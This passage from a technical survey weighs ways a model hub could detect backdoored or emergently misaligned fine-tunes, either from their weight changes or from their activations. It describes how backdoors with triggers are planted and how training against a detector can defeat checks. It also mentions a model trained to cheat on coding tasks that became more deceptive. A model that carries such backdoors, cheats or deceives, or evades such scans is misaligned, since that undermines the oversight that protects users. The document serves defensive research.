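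The uploader might instead add the adapter to the base model and publish the full 14 GB. The scanner would then have to subtract the base model's matrices to recover the delta. The result should have a rank of at most 32, apart from rounding errors, as Horwitz and colleagues noted in 2024. If the rank is much higher, the uploader may have trained the model further or the scanner may have subtracted the wrong base.

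Reading only four layers would be risky, since Turner, Soligo and colleagues misaligned a model with a rank-1 adapter in a single layer. A safer plan is to sample entries from every matrix and fetch in full only the matrices that differ from the base. Even a rank-1 change normally alters most entries in a matrix, so a sample should reveal it unless rounding has hidden it.

### How many base models need reference material

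A check needs material for each base model, such as its weights, its activations on a set of prompts, or a misalignment direction measured in it. Derivatives are concentrated in a few families. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 count of 151,448 derivatives for Alibaba's Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models, and ratios in the same report imply about 58,000 for Meta's. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000, perhaps because it counts differently. For example, in mid-2025 more than 113,000 models used Qwen as a base, but more than 200,000 repositories carried a Qwen tag, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

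New uploads are even more concentrated in a few model families. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Qwen models and 11% on Meta's Llama. The count excludes GGUF copies and covers only derivatives of about 1,500 prominent language models.

A family can include several base models, however. Qwen3 alone has 66 models, and material from one size will not fit the arrays of another. In the *Base model explorer*, the eight most used bases had between 7,997 and 36,443 derivatives each, and together accounted for 44% of the models with a tag. About 55 bases would cover 80% of tagged derivatives if the counts keep falling in inverse proportion to rank, or about 115 if they fall as steeply as they do from fourth place to eighth. Covering 90% would take between about 95 and 370.

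These are rough extrapolations from an old snapshot that includes image models, and developers now release more sizes per family. But some popular bases are copies of others. Unsloth, a community account that republishes models in forms convenient for fine-tuning, is now the third-largest source of derivatives, and many of its models are versions of Qwen. A hub can reuse the original's reference material for an unmodified copy, so it could probably cover most language-model derivatives with one or two hundred bases.

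## Checks that read only the weight changes

Once a scanner has the weight delta (ΔW), it can look there for signs of bad behavior without running either model. The hub then wouldn't have to run every upload or choose test questions for it. The hard part is knowing what a bad change looks like. A scanner could compare ΔW with the change from a fine-tune known to be bad, feed summary statistics of ΔW to a trained classifier, or translate ΔW into words for a reader to judge.

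Researchers have tested these designs mostly on backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until the prompt contains a trigger, such as a phrase that only the attacker knows. An emergently misaligned model usually needs no trigger, so a method that detects backdoored models could easily miss emergently misaligned ones.

### Comparing the change with a bad direction

Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, get a reference for bad behavior by fine-tuning the same model twice. They ask the model simple questions under an instruction to be evil and save its answers, then do the same under the opposite instruction. One copy of the model trains on the evil answers and another on the good ones, both without the instructions, so each copy learns to behave that way unprompted. The "evil" direction is the difference between their weights:

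w = θ₊ − θ₋

Here θ₊ is the weights of the evil copy and θ₋ is the weights of the good one. Both copies also learn things unrelated to evil, such as how long an answer should be, and subtracting one set of weights from the other cancels much of this.

To check an upload, the scanner computes the cosine similarity between its weight delta and w:

cos(ΔW, w) = ⟨ΔW, w⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ · ‖w‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out the size of both changes. In the toy layer, fine-tuning changed the four weights by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose the evil copy changed them by 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0, and the good copy by 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.2. Subtracting the good copy's changes from the evil copy's gives w = (0.2, 0, 0, 0.2), so the similarity is 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.283), or about 0.71.

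Fierro and Roger computed this similarity for updates from emergent-misalignment datasets and from control datasets. They built the evil direction in two ways, from personality questions and from emergent-misalignment datasets. Apart from a few odd cases, the similarity was enough to tell which updates came from misaligning data. They fine-tuned with LoRA because it worked better for this purpose than full fine-tuning. The check requires no examples of the model misbehaving. But Fierro and Roger call their evidence "preliminary", and they question how useful one possibly unreliable number would be in practice. They also compared known bad datasets with chosen controls, so their results don't give a false positive rate for ordinary uploads.

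A hub would have to decide how much similarity is suspicious. Real fine-tunes resemble one another far more than random directions do. Two random directions in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix typically have a cosine of about 1/4,096, or 0.0002, but a cosine about 80 times larger, 0.02, may mean very little between real fine-tunes.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found this problem with a related measure on Qwen2.5-14B. The measure starts from a gradient, the direction in weight space that would most increase the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Nadaf measured the cosine between that gradient and the first training step on several datasets. A random direction scored 0.0000029, while every step on real text scored near 0.02. Insecure code scored 0.0192, but harmless chat scored 0.0233, and insecure code with the link between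 requests and answers destroyed scored 0.0316. No threshold on this measure would therefore catch insecure code and spare harmless chat. The finished updates of three misaligned models scored five to seven times lower than the first step on insecure code, though comparing a finished update with a first step is not quite fair.

This doesn't refute Fierro and Roger, who compare finished fine-tunes with each other and use no gradient. If anything, Nadaf's results favor building reference directions from weight changes. A "persona" direction that Nadaf found in the model's activations and translated into weight space accounted for only 0.3% of the misaligned models' weight changes. A set of directions built from those weight changes accounted for far more. That result is partly circular because the directions came from the same three models. A fair test would use misaligned models that weren't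 used to build the directions.

### Adding harmless references

If all fine-tunes look somewhat alike, a scanner can measure the resemblance to harmless ones as well. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, do this with a method called TRACE. They fine-tune copies of a base model on three kinds of data, which teach it to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do ordinary tasks such as math and coding. Averaging the weight deltas from the first kind gives μ_C. Averaging the other two kinds, with equal weight for each, gives μ_N. For an unknown upload, TRACE looks for the mixture of the two that comes closest to its delta, with neither amount below zero:

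ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

The score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N), so a score near 1 means the weight change looks like training on harmful compliance. Features common to all fine-tunes appear in both averages, so they should no longer raise the score by themselves.

Bao and colleagues tried this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. TRACE's AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00 in four settings. In the most convincing one, the paired models were trained on identical harmful requests, but one learned to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE separated these with an AUROC of 0.988, so it was detecting what the models had learned to do, not just the topic of the requests. Models with higher TRACE scores also gave in to jailbreak prompts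 more often, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.93.

The method needs little reference material. Four to eight fine-tunes of each kind, or 12 to 24 small training runs per base model, worked nearly as well as the full set of sixteen. References from LoRA fine-tunes also ranked full fine-tunes in nearly the right order. This is surprising because the harmful directions from LoRA and full fine-tuning had a cosine of 0.006 or less in three of the four models. A plain similarity check that used a LoRA direction on a full fine-tune might therefore detect almost nothing. Even with a correct ranking, one threshold may not suit both kinds of upload.

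TRACE detects training on harmful compliance, not emergent misalignment. But its method would be easy to repeat with bad medical or financial advice as the harmful reference and good advice on the same questions as the harmless reference. That seems like the most natural next experiment for a hub.

### Summarizing the shape of the change

A classifier can also work from a few summary numbers, without any reference direction. The numbers come from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into column-and-row pairs and sorts them by strength:

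ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each pair, v is a pattern in the layer's input, u is what the layer adds to its output when that pattern occurs, and the singular value σ is the strength of the effect. The toy layer's delta needs only one pair.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reason that a backdoor teaches one simple association between a trigger and a response, so the first pair should dominate. They compute five statistics. The table shows four of them for two invented rank-4 adapters, one with singular values of 4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other with 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5.

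| Statistic | Formula | Concentrated adapter | Spread-out adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 4 | 2 |
| Overall size | √(Σσⱼ²) | 4.05 | 2.74 |
| Share of the first pair | σ₁ / Σσⱼ | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Entropy, with πⱼ = σⱼ / Σσⱼ | −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ | 0.71 | 1.28 |

The fifth is the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which MoTHer also uses to tell a parent model from its child. Each adapter gets 20 numbers, five for each of the four main weight matrices in an attention layer (the query, key, value and output projections). A logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds the results and turns the total into a probability that the adapter has a backdoor.

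The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of three base models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters per model. They tested each classifier on another 50 harmless and 50 backdoored adapters, and no classifier made an error.

The 100% accuracy comes from a narrow test. The backdoored test adapters had the same two triggers as the training ones, the rare string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The harmless test adapters came from four datasets that were all in the training set too. Every adapter had rank 16 and changed only the 21st layer, which the researchers preferred because the two groups differed most in late layers. The test therefore shows that the classifier can detect new copies of attacks it was trained on, made by the same people with the same recipe. It didn't cover unfamiliar backdoors, or a stranger's adapter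 that changes every layer at some other rank. Zero errors in 50 harmless adapters is also compatible with a true false positive rate of almost 6%.

Other work suggests that the results of these checks depend heavily on the training recipe. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measured how unevenly the weight change was spread across a model's matrices. This single statistic separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On the 7B version, the AUROC fell to 0.65 because the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. A threshold set for rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Lelle points out that an adapter's configuration file gives its rank, so a scanner could keep one threshold per rank. It would also need separate thresholds for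 each base model.

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) reports a stranger failure. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. Some came from preference training, which teaches a model to favor one of two answers, but with the preferences reversed so that the model learned to favor the harmful one. A classifier using spectral statistics separated these adapters from healthy ones without error. However, the healthy adapters came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the classifier may have learned partly to recognize the training method. Paul then took a classifier trained on preference-trained and healthy adapters and tested it on a third group, made by writing a behavior direction directly into the adapter's matrices. It rated all of them healthier than every preference-trained adapter, an AUROC of 0.00. Adapters like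 those in the third group are unlikely to be uploaded because they produced gibberish, but they show that a method can be perfect on one kind of harmful adapter and exactly wrong on another.

Only one of these weight statistics has been tested on models that strangers uploaded. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) compared 57 public models altered to remove refusals with 37 harmless fine-tunes, merges and instruction-tuned models. The statistic is σ₁² / Σσᵢ², the share of the squared change in the first pair, averaged over matrices in the middle layers. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90. With a threshold set on other model families, it caught 72% of the altered models and flagged 11% of the harmless ones.

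That is a respectable result on messy real files, but the target was unusually easy for this statistic. The common way of removing refusals edits the weights along one direction, so the change is close to a single pair. Hurtado notes that the statistic responds to any low-rank edit, including one that makes a model safer. A rank-1 adapter scores exactly 1 whatever it has learned. Some rank-1 adapters may well be misaligned, but a scanner using this statistic could not distinguish them from harmless ones.

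### Translating the change into words

A weight change could be easier to judge if it were described in text. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) wrote a script that summarizes a weight delta on one page and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra review the summary.

In its last step, a language model scores every possible next word fragment, or token, by multiplying its internal state by a matrix E, which has one row per token. The script multiplies E by the output direction u of a weight change instead, which works because u has the same length as the internal state. If Eu is far higher for "invalid" than for other tokens, the fine-tune has probably changed how the model writes that word.

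Bulut's page has two tables. For the first, the script takes the strongest output directions of ΔW in every layer (2,304 for the small model in the main experiment) and lists the 40 tokens that stand out most. It ranks a token lower if harmless fine-tunes affect it too. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the table shows that a token is involved but not whether the model now writes it more or less often.

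The second table settles the sign, but covers only the feed-forward block of the last layer, a part that transforms the state at each position separately. Call the block f and the stored vector of a token e. The script computes

d = f_new(e) − f_base(e)

for 115 tokens taken from the answers to six example tasks, and lists the five tokens with the highest scores in Ed. It also compares each score with those from 22 clean fine-tunes. No text goes through either model.

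The main backdoor made the model replace the host name ending ".test" with ".invalid" in code that makes web requests whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The page for one model with this backdoor had a row showing that the fine-tune raised "invalid" at the token "test", which none of the 22 clean fine-tunes did. The reviewer also got a short brief on what the fine-tune was supposed to change, so it could tell intended changes from hidden ones.

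GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean fine-tunes (2.2%). When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the backdoor, it flagged none of the 47. It flagged 41 when he deleted the same number of other rows, so its verdicts depended on the evidence in the weights.

The same reviewer did better with a page made by running the models. The base model and the fine-tune each read the six example tasks with their answers, which takes twelve forward passes. The page lists tokens that the fine-tune makes at least twice as likely as the base model does. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor still affected the probabilities.

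| Models reviewed | Flagged from the weights | Flagged after twelve forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The difference in backdoors caught could be chance for full fine-tunes, but it is far too large to be chance for adapters. Part of the reason is the page's design. These adapters changed only attention matrices, so the second table was empty. A page built for adapters might do better, and a hub would need one because adapters are the uploads whose weight deltas are easiest to get.

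Bulut reports other limits. A simple script that looked for new words in host names also caught 40 of the 47 backdoors, though it flagged 26 clean models, compared with 7 for GPT-6 Astra. The reviewer missed all 12 backdoors that changed one character of a host name, and caught only 2 of 16 harmful models whose backdoors another language model had proposed. The method also assumes a correct brief, but a hub has only the model card, which an attacker would write too.

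*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a statistic for detecting a backdoor's trigger instead of its response. The statistic ranked a token from the trigger phrase first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. In eight more models, trained with a penalty against this kind of detection, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights, but not in the overall ranking. An attacker who knows the method can therefore defeat it in its current form.

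### Directions that need a running model

Much of this work builds on *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), which argued that the strongest singular vectors of ΔW correspond to the behaviors a model has newly learned. The method takes the top 20 output directions from each of two matrices per layer. While the model is in use, it records how closely the activations normally align with each direction and flags any alignment outside its usual range. Across nine sets of backdoored models, it caught 93% to 100% of responses to triggered prompts, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

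These figures do not describe an upload check, because the alarm goes off when somebody uses the trigger, which a hub inspecting a new file doesn't know. When Bao and colleagues adapted the same singular vectors to detect harmful training from the weights alone, the AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.66, not much better than guessing.

Another experiment by Zhong and Raghunathan is more relevant to misalignment. They examined the directions in official chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama and found what the developers had concentrated on, including math problems, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. These are general habits with no secret trigger, so the leading directions of ΔW carry information about broad changes, but someone still has to work out what each direction means and whether it is bad.

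### From backdoors to emergent misalignment

Some of the backdoor results probably don't carry over. Bulut's page works because the backdoor swaps one recognizable word for another. A model that tells a kayaker to leave the helmet at home uses the same vocabulary as one that gives good advice, so there may be no odd word to list. Bulut mentions one small experiment on a broad trait, sycophancy (flattering the user). In four attempts, a leading language model given only the weights could not tell which of two fine-tunes of the same 270M model was sycophantic. It could tell once it was given attention patterns from running them.

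The spectral classifiers have a different problem. They rely on backdoors being simpler than harmless tasks. Emergent misalignment may also be simple, since a general solution is more efficient for the model to learn than a narrow one, but so are many harmless changes of tone or style. Nobody seems to have tested the 20 statistics on misaligned and well-behaved adapters trained on the same questions.

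TRACE's results on backdoors are also direct evidence that references for one kind of harm can be poor at detecting another. With its original references, TRACE had an AUROC of 0.232 on backdoored models, usually rating them less harmful than clean ones. Bao and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.721 by adding 24 backdoored reference fine-tunes per base model. A hub will probably need references for emergent misalignment as well, and a low score on a backdoor check is weak evidence that a model is not misaligned.

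The clearest error rates for detecting emergent misalignment come from a weight check that Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used only as a baseline in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They saved adapters every ten steps while fine-tuning four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and counted an adapter as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. For each model, they fitted a predictor on four datasets and tested it on three others, which gave 468 saved adapters, 217 of them dangerous.

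The overall size of ΔW was a poor predictor, missing half of the dangerous adapters and flagging 17% of the safe ones. Using a separate size for each layer reduced these rates to 17.1% and 10.8%, with an AUROC of 0.937. That is surprisingly good for numbers that contain no information about the direction of the change. But all the runs used the same rank and number of examples, and many of the safe adapters were early snapshots from runs that later became dangerous, so the size of the change partly measured how long training had gone on. On a hub, training length mostly reflects how much data the uploader had. Rao and colleagues also found that a model's internal representations drifted back and forth whether it was becoming more aligned or less, so the distance from the base model may not show which way it has moved.

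On the same saved adapters, a monitor that ran each model on 115 neutral prompts and read its activations made far fewer mistakes.

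## Checks that run the model on a few prompts

That monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous adapters (1.8%) and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). It runs each model on ordinary questions, such as what the model's favorite music is, and records the activations at the point where an answer would begin, without generating the answer.

### One pass per prompt

A hub would fix a list of prompts and run each one once through the base model and once through the upload. At a chosen layer, prompt xᵢ produces activations h_base(xᵢ) in one model and h_up(xᵢ) in the other, each a list of several thousand numbers. The scanner averages the difference over all N prompts and projects it onto a misalignment direction d of length 1:

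Δ = (1/N) Σ [h_up(xᵢ) − h_base(xᵢ)]

score = Δ · d

A high score means that fine-tuning has moved the activations a long way in the direction associated with misalignment.

In the toy layer, two inputs can stand in for prompts:

| Input | Base model | Derivative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 2, 4 | 2.7, 5.4 | 0.7, 1.4 |
| (2, 1) | 4, 3 | 4.4, 3.8 | 0.4, 0.8 |
| Average | 3, 3.5 | 3.55, 4.6 | 0.55, 1.1 |

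If d is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 1.21. The average shift has a length of 1.23, so nearly all of it lies along d. If d were (0.8, −0.6), the same shift would score −0.22. Some models have much larger activations than others, so Nghiem and colleagues divide the score by the length of the base model's average activation. Here that length is 4.61, so the score of 1.21 becomes 0.26.

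The hub needs to run the base model only once. The average difference between the two models' activations equals the difference between their average activations, so the hub can store the base model's average and reuse it for every derivative. For a layer with 4,096 activations, the stored average takes up about 8 KB at two bytes per activation. It is valid only if both models read exactly the same text, so the scanner should use the base model's chat template for both. The scanner would then need a separate check for anything hidden in the uploader's template.

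The hub's prompts will usually differ from the uploader's training data. Zhang and colleagues compared the activation shifts that fine-tuning caused on training prompts with those on unrelated test prompts, and found moderate to high overlap. The shifts were more alike when the base model represented the two sets of prompts similarly, which is a reason for the hub to use varied prompts. Nghiem and colleagues, for example, mix technical, ethical, emotional, casual and pushy questions.

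### A direction that carries over between datasets

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, studied a copy of Qwen2.5-14B that gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time after being fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They averaged its activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned answers, which gave one direction for each of the 48 layers. When they added a direction from the middle layers to the activations of the ordinary chat model, up to 50% of its answers became misaligned.

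Soligo and colleagues also took a direction from a smaller medical fine-tune and removed it from the activations of a model tuned on reckless sports advice. Misaligned answers fell from 20.2% to 4.5%, so most of the sports model's misalignment depended on that direction. This is good evidence that a hub could use one direction for several kinds of bad data. But they were removing misalignment from models they knew to be misaligned, so the experiment doesn't show how often a hub's score would be wrong.

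Running the model can be worth the effort because it can reveal connections that a scanner would miss if it only read the adapter file. A rank-1 adapter adds a fixed direction to the activations, in varying amounts. The same researchers found that in one misaligned model, this direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the medical direction at the same layer. But when they added each direction to the model separately, the changes in later layers had a similarity of 0.42.

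### A feature that rises before behavior does

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder to find a misalignment direction in GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction, and many have a recognizable meaning. The researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, picked out the features that had grown most, and tested which ones could switch misalignment on and off. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Its increase separated all their misaligned models from all their aligned ones, even with a single prompt.

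They then varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. The feature rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were insecure code or subtly wrong health advice. At that share, the behavioral test, which grades answers to the 44 prompts, still measured 0% misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for insecure code.

Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning, which makes sense for a developer who is still training a model. An uploaded model has usually finished training, so a hub would have to decide whether a raised feature with a clean behavioral test is a hidden problem or a false alarm. It can be a real problem, judging by another of their models, which they had trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model also had a raised feature and scored 0% on the main test, but other tests showed that it had become more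 deceptive.

They acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what misbehavior to look for, a grader could recognize it easily, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. A hub would also need an autoencoder for each open model. Autoencoders exist for some popular models, and *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) used them with two Llama models and one Qwen model.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu provide further evidence that misalignment features carry over between datasets. They found 20 such features in a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on bad financial advice. They then trained fresh copies of the model on six other kinds of bad data, with a penalty whenever fine-tuning pushed those features in the misaligned direction. At one strength of the penalty, misalignment fell by an average of 93%, but with longer training it returned through other features. Most uploaders have no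 reason to train against a hub's check, but someone who wanted to evade it could probably use a similar method.

### Finding out what a fine-tune was about

A scanner can also compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning without using a misalignment direction. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 samples of random web text before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens and translated it into related words. For a Qwen2.5-7B tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also added the difference to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests, which exaggerated what it had learned. The finance model then promoted high-growth stocks when asked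 to tell a joke.

The researchers gave this material to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of each fine-tune. The agent could also ask the models five questions. It identified at least the broad purpose of 91% of 33 fine-tunes, while an agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39% with 50 questions.

The 91% success rate covers all 33 models, so it is not a detection rate for misalignment. Only six of the models were emergently misaligned, and most of the others had learned false facts. The agent could succeed on a misaligned model just by naming the topic, such as medicine. When it had the activation results but couldn't ask questions, it reliably recognized bad training data or odd behavior in three of the six misaligned models.

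A hub could still use this method to check model cards. If an upload's card describes a recipe assistant but its activations point to stock trading, a person should probably review it. The check would miss a medical assistant trained on bad medical advice, because its activations would match its card.

The traces also depend on narrow training data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened them considerably, and broad chat training left little or no trace. Many uploaders train on mixed data, so the method would probably work less well on a hub than in these experiments. The choice of base model matters less, since the agent did about as well when Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with the developer's raw model.

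### Misalignment, content or style

If bad answers differ from good ones in topic, length or tone, a direction computed from the two will include those differences. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) raised this objection to their own directions in October, in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and computed a direction for each copy from 50 pairs of answers. At one middle layer, fine-tuning raised the cosine similarity between each model's activations and its direction on all ten test prompts, by 0.07 to 0.09 on average. Haseeb and Tahir decline to treat the direction as a direct measure of misalignment because it may encode content or style. They also trained a harmless medical model but give no comparable figure for it, so an increase of 0.07 to 0.09 could be ordinary for fine-tuning.

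Topic alone can't explain why a medical direction removed misalignment learned from sports, although a shared tone of careless confidence might. Haseeb and Tahir's next experiment answers their own objection better. They found the attention heads (units that move information between parts of a text) that contributed most to the direction, then replaced the outputs of the top five in each model with the base model's. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model, while replacing random heads did not reduce them. The effect was weaker in the medical model, where misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, compared with 33.5% when random heads were replaced. A direction that captured only style would be unlikely to identify heads that affect misalignment this much.

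In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) tested four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Syed took the average difference in activations between each base model and a copy trained on insecure code. This direction separated the two models' activations with 99.6% accuracy. The same procedure with secure code, tried on one of the four models, gave 50%, which is no better than guessing. Syed concludes that the direction reflects what the model learned, not just that it was fine-tuned.

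There are three reasons to doubt this. Syed tested the direction on the same prompts and models used to compute it, which makes high accuracy easy to get. The secure-code effect size was exactly zero, which is odd because any fine-tuning normally moves the activations somewhat. Syed also measured misbehavior by counting answers that contained unrequested code, which is itself a measure of content.

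Nghiem and colleagues ran a more convincing control. They trained pairs of models on identical sports questions, giving one model reckless answers and the other safety-minded ones. The safety-minded answers shifted the activations 72% as far as the reckless ones did in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen, so much of the shift was unrelated to misalignment. Their monitor still flagged only 0.9% of the safe adapters saved during these runs and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of eight dangerous adapters.

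### Seven directions instead of one

The monitor uses seven directions, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find the harmlessness direction, Nghiem and colleagues asked the original model the same 30 questions with instructions to be safe and with instructions to ignore safety, then subtracted one set of average activations from the other. This step doesn't require a misaligned model. They then used fine-tunes whose answers they had graded to train a predictor that converts the seven scores into an expected rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raises an alarm if that rate exceeds 6%.

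| What the monitor uses | Dangerous adapters missed | Safe adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Only the size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |

With seven style directions, such as humor and formality, the monitor missed 36.9% of the dangerous adapters, which is further evidence that style is not the whole explanation.

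Measuring change along one direction was not enough because harmless and harmful training often push a model the same way. In Llama and Gemma, training on school math moved the seven scores in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Long harmless training can therefore look dangerous. When Nghiem and colleagues trained on 5,000 ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on distance along the main axis of change flagged about 69% of the saved adapters. Adjusting for the number of training steps reduced this to 2.8% or less, but a hub often won't know that number. The adjustment did not reliably help alarms that used all seven scores, and one version flagged 95% of the harmless Llama adapters.

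The 2.0% false alarm rate also comes from a narrow sample. All five false alarms occurred in training runs that later became dangerous. The 12 runs that stayed harmless produced none, but they all used the same dataset of number sequences, which doesn't represent the range of what people upload.

Dangerous full fine-tunes were harder to detect than dangerous adapters. A monitor calibrated on adapters was good at ranking dangerous full fine-tunes above safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its threshold was too high and it missed 21.7% of the dangerous ones. Nghiem and colleagues found that adapters and full fine-tuning moved the seven scores in similar directions. But Nadaf describes a result by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which an adapter trained on insecure code moved a 32-billion-parameter model toward a misaligned persona and full fine-tuning on the same data did not. A hub should probably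 calibrate its monitor separately for the two kinds of upload.

The monitor never raised an alarm when training started from an already misaligned model. This is another reason to compare an upload with the closest official release.

### Compared with grading the answers

The alternative is to grade the model's answers. Haseeb and Tahir did this with 168 prompts and eight answers per prompt, each answer up to 600 tokens long.

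| | Activation check (Nghiem and colleagues) | Graded answers (Haseeb and Tahir) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 115 | 168 |
| Answers | None | 1,344 |
| Tokens the model writes | None | Up to 806,400 |
| Calls to a grader | None | 1,344 |

A model can read a whole prompt in one forward pass, but it needs a new pass for each token it writes. If prompts average 30 tokens, the activation check requires the model to read about 3,500 tokens and write none. A behavioral test can be much smaller than Haseeb and Tahir's. Nghiem and colleagues used 72 answers per model, which would total at most 43,200 tokens at 600 tokens each.

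A small test easily misses rare misbehavior. If 2% of a model's answers are misaligned, a sample of 72 answers will contain no misaligned ones about 23% of the time. The test may also ask questions that don't trigger the misbehavior. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that general test questions failed to reveal misalignment in experiments where the bad data was diluted or the model was later fine-tuned on harmless data. The models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled their training data.

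An activation check does not need the model to misbehave during the test, but it too can measure the wrong thing. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, the model recommended more illegal acts but did not make more factual errors. A hub that tracked only this feature might therefore miss a model that mostly gives false information. Grading that produces only one number can have the same weakness. Domingues and colleagues found fine-tunes that had the same misalignment rate on the standard eight questions but behaved badly in different ways.

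The activation check also gave less advance warning than Wang and colleagues' results might suggest. Of 24 runs by Nghiem and colleagues that became dangerous, the alarm came at the same saved adapter as the misbehavior in 16, earlier in four and later in four. The check can't fully replace graded answers, because its predictor and threshold were learned from them. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using it to decide which models are worth testing with graded answers.

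### A direction for each base model

| Study | Models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | 14 billion |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Undisclosed |
| Minder and colleagues | Gemma, Llama, Qwen | 1–32 billion |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Qwen2.5 | 3 billion |
| Syed | Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Ministral 3 | 1–3 billion |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Phi-4 | 7–14 billion |
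| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen2.5 | 1–8 billion |

A scanner can't directly apply a direction found in one base model to another, because models can differ in the number of activations per layer. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584, for example, while Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. Even when the numbers match, the activation at a given position can represent different things in different models.

Syed tried to translate directions between model families by running both models on the same prompts and fitting a linear map from one set of activations to the other. The translated directions separated aligned from misaligned activations with 23% to 93% accuracy, depending on the pair. Some estimates were very uncertain, and the 93% figure had a confidence interval from 8% to 97%. In six of the 12 pairings, removing the translated direction reduced unwanted code in the answers, but removing random or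 unrelated directions often worked about as well. Translation is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the direction in each base model.

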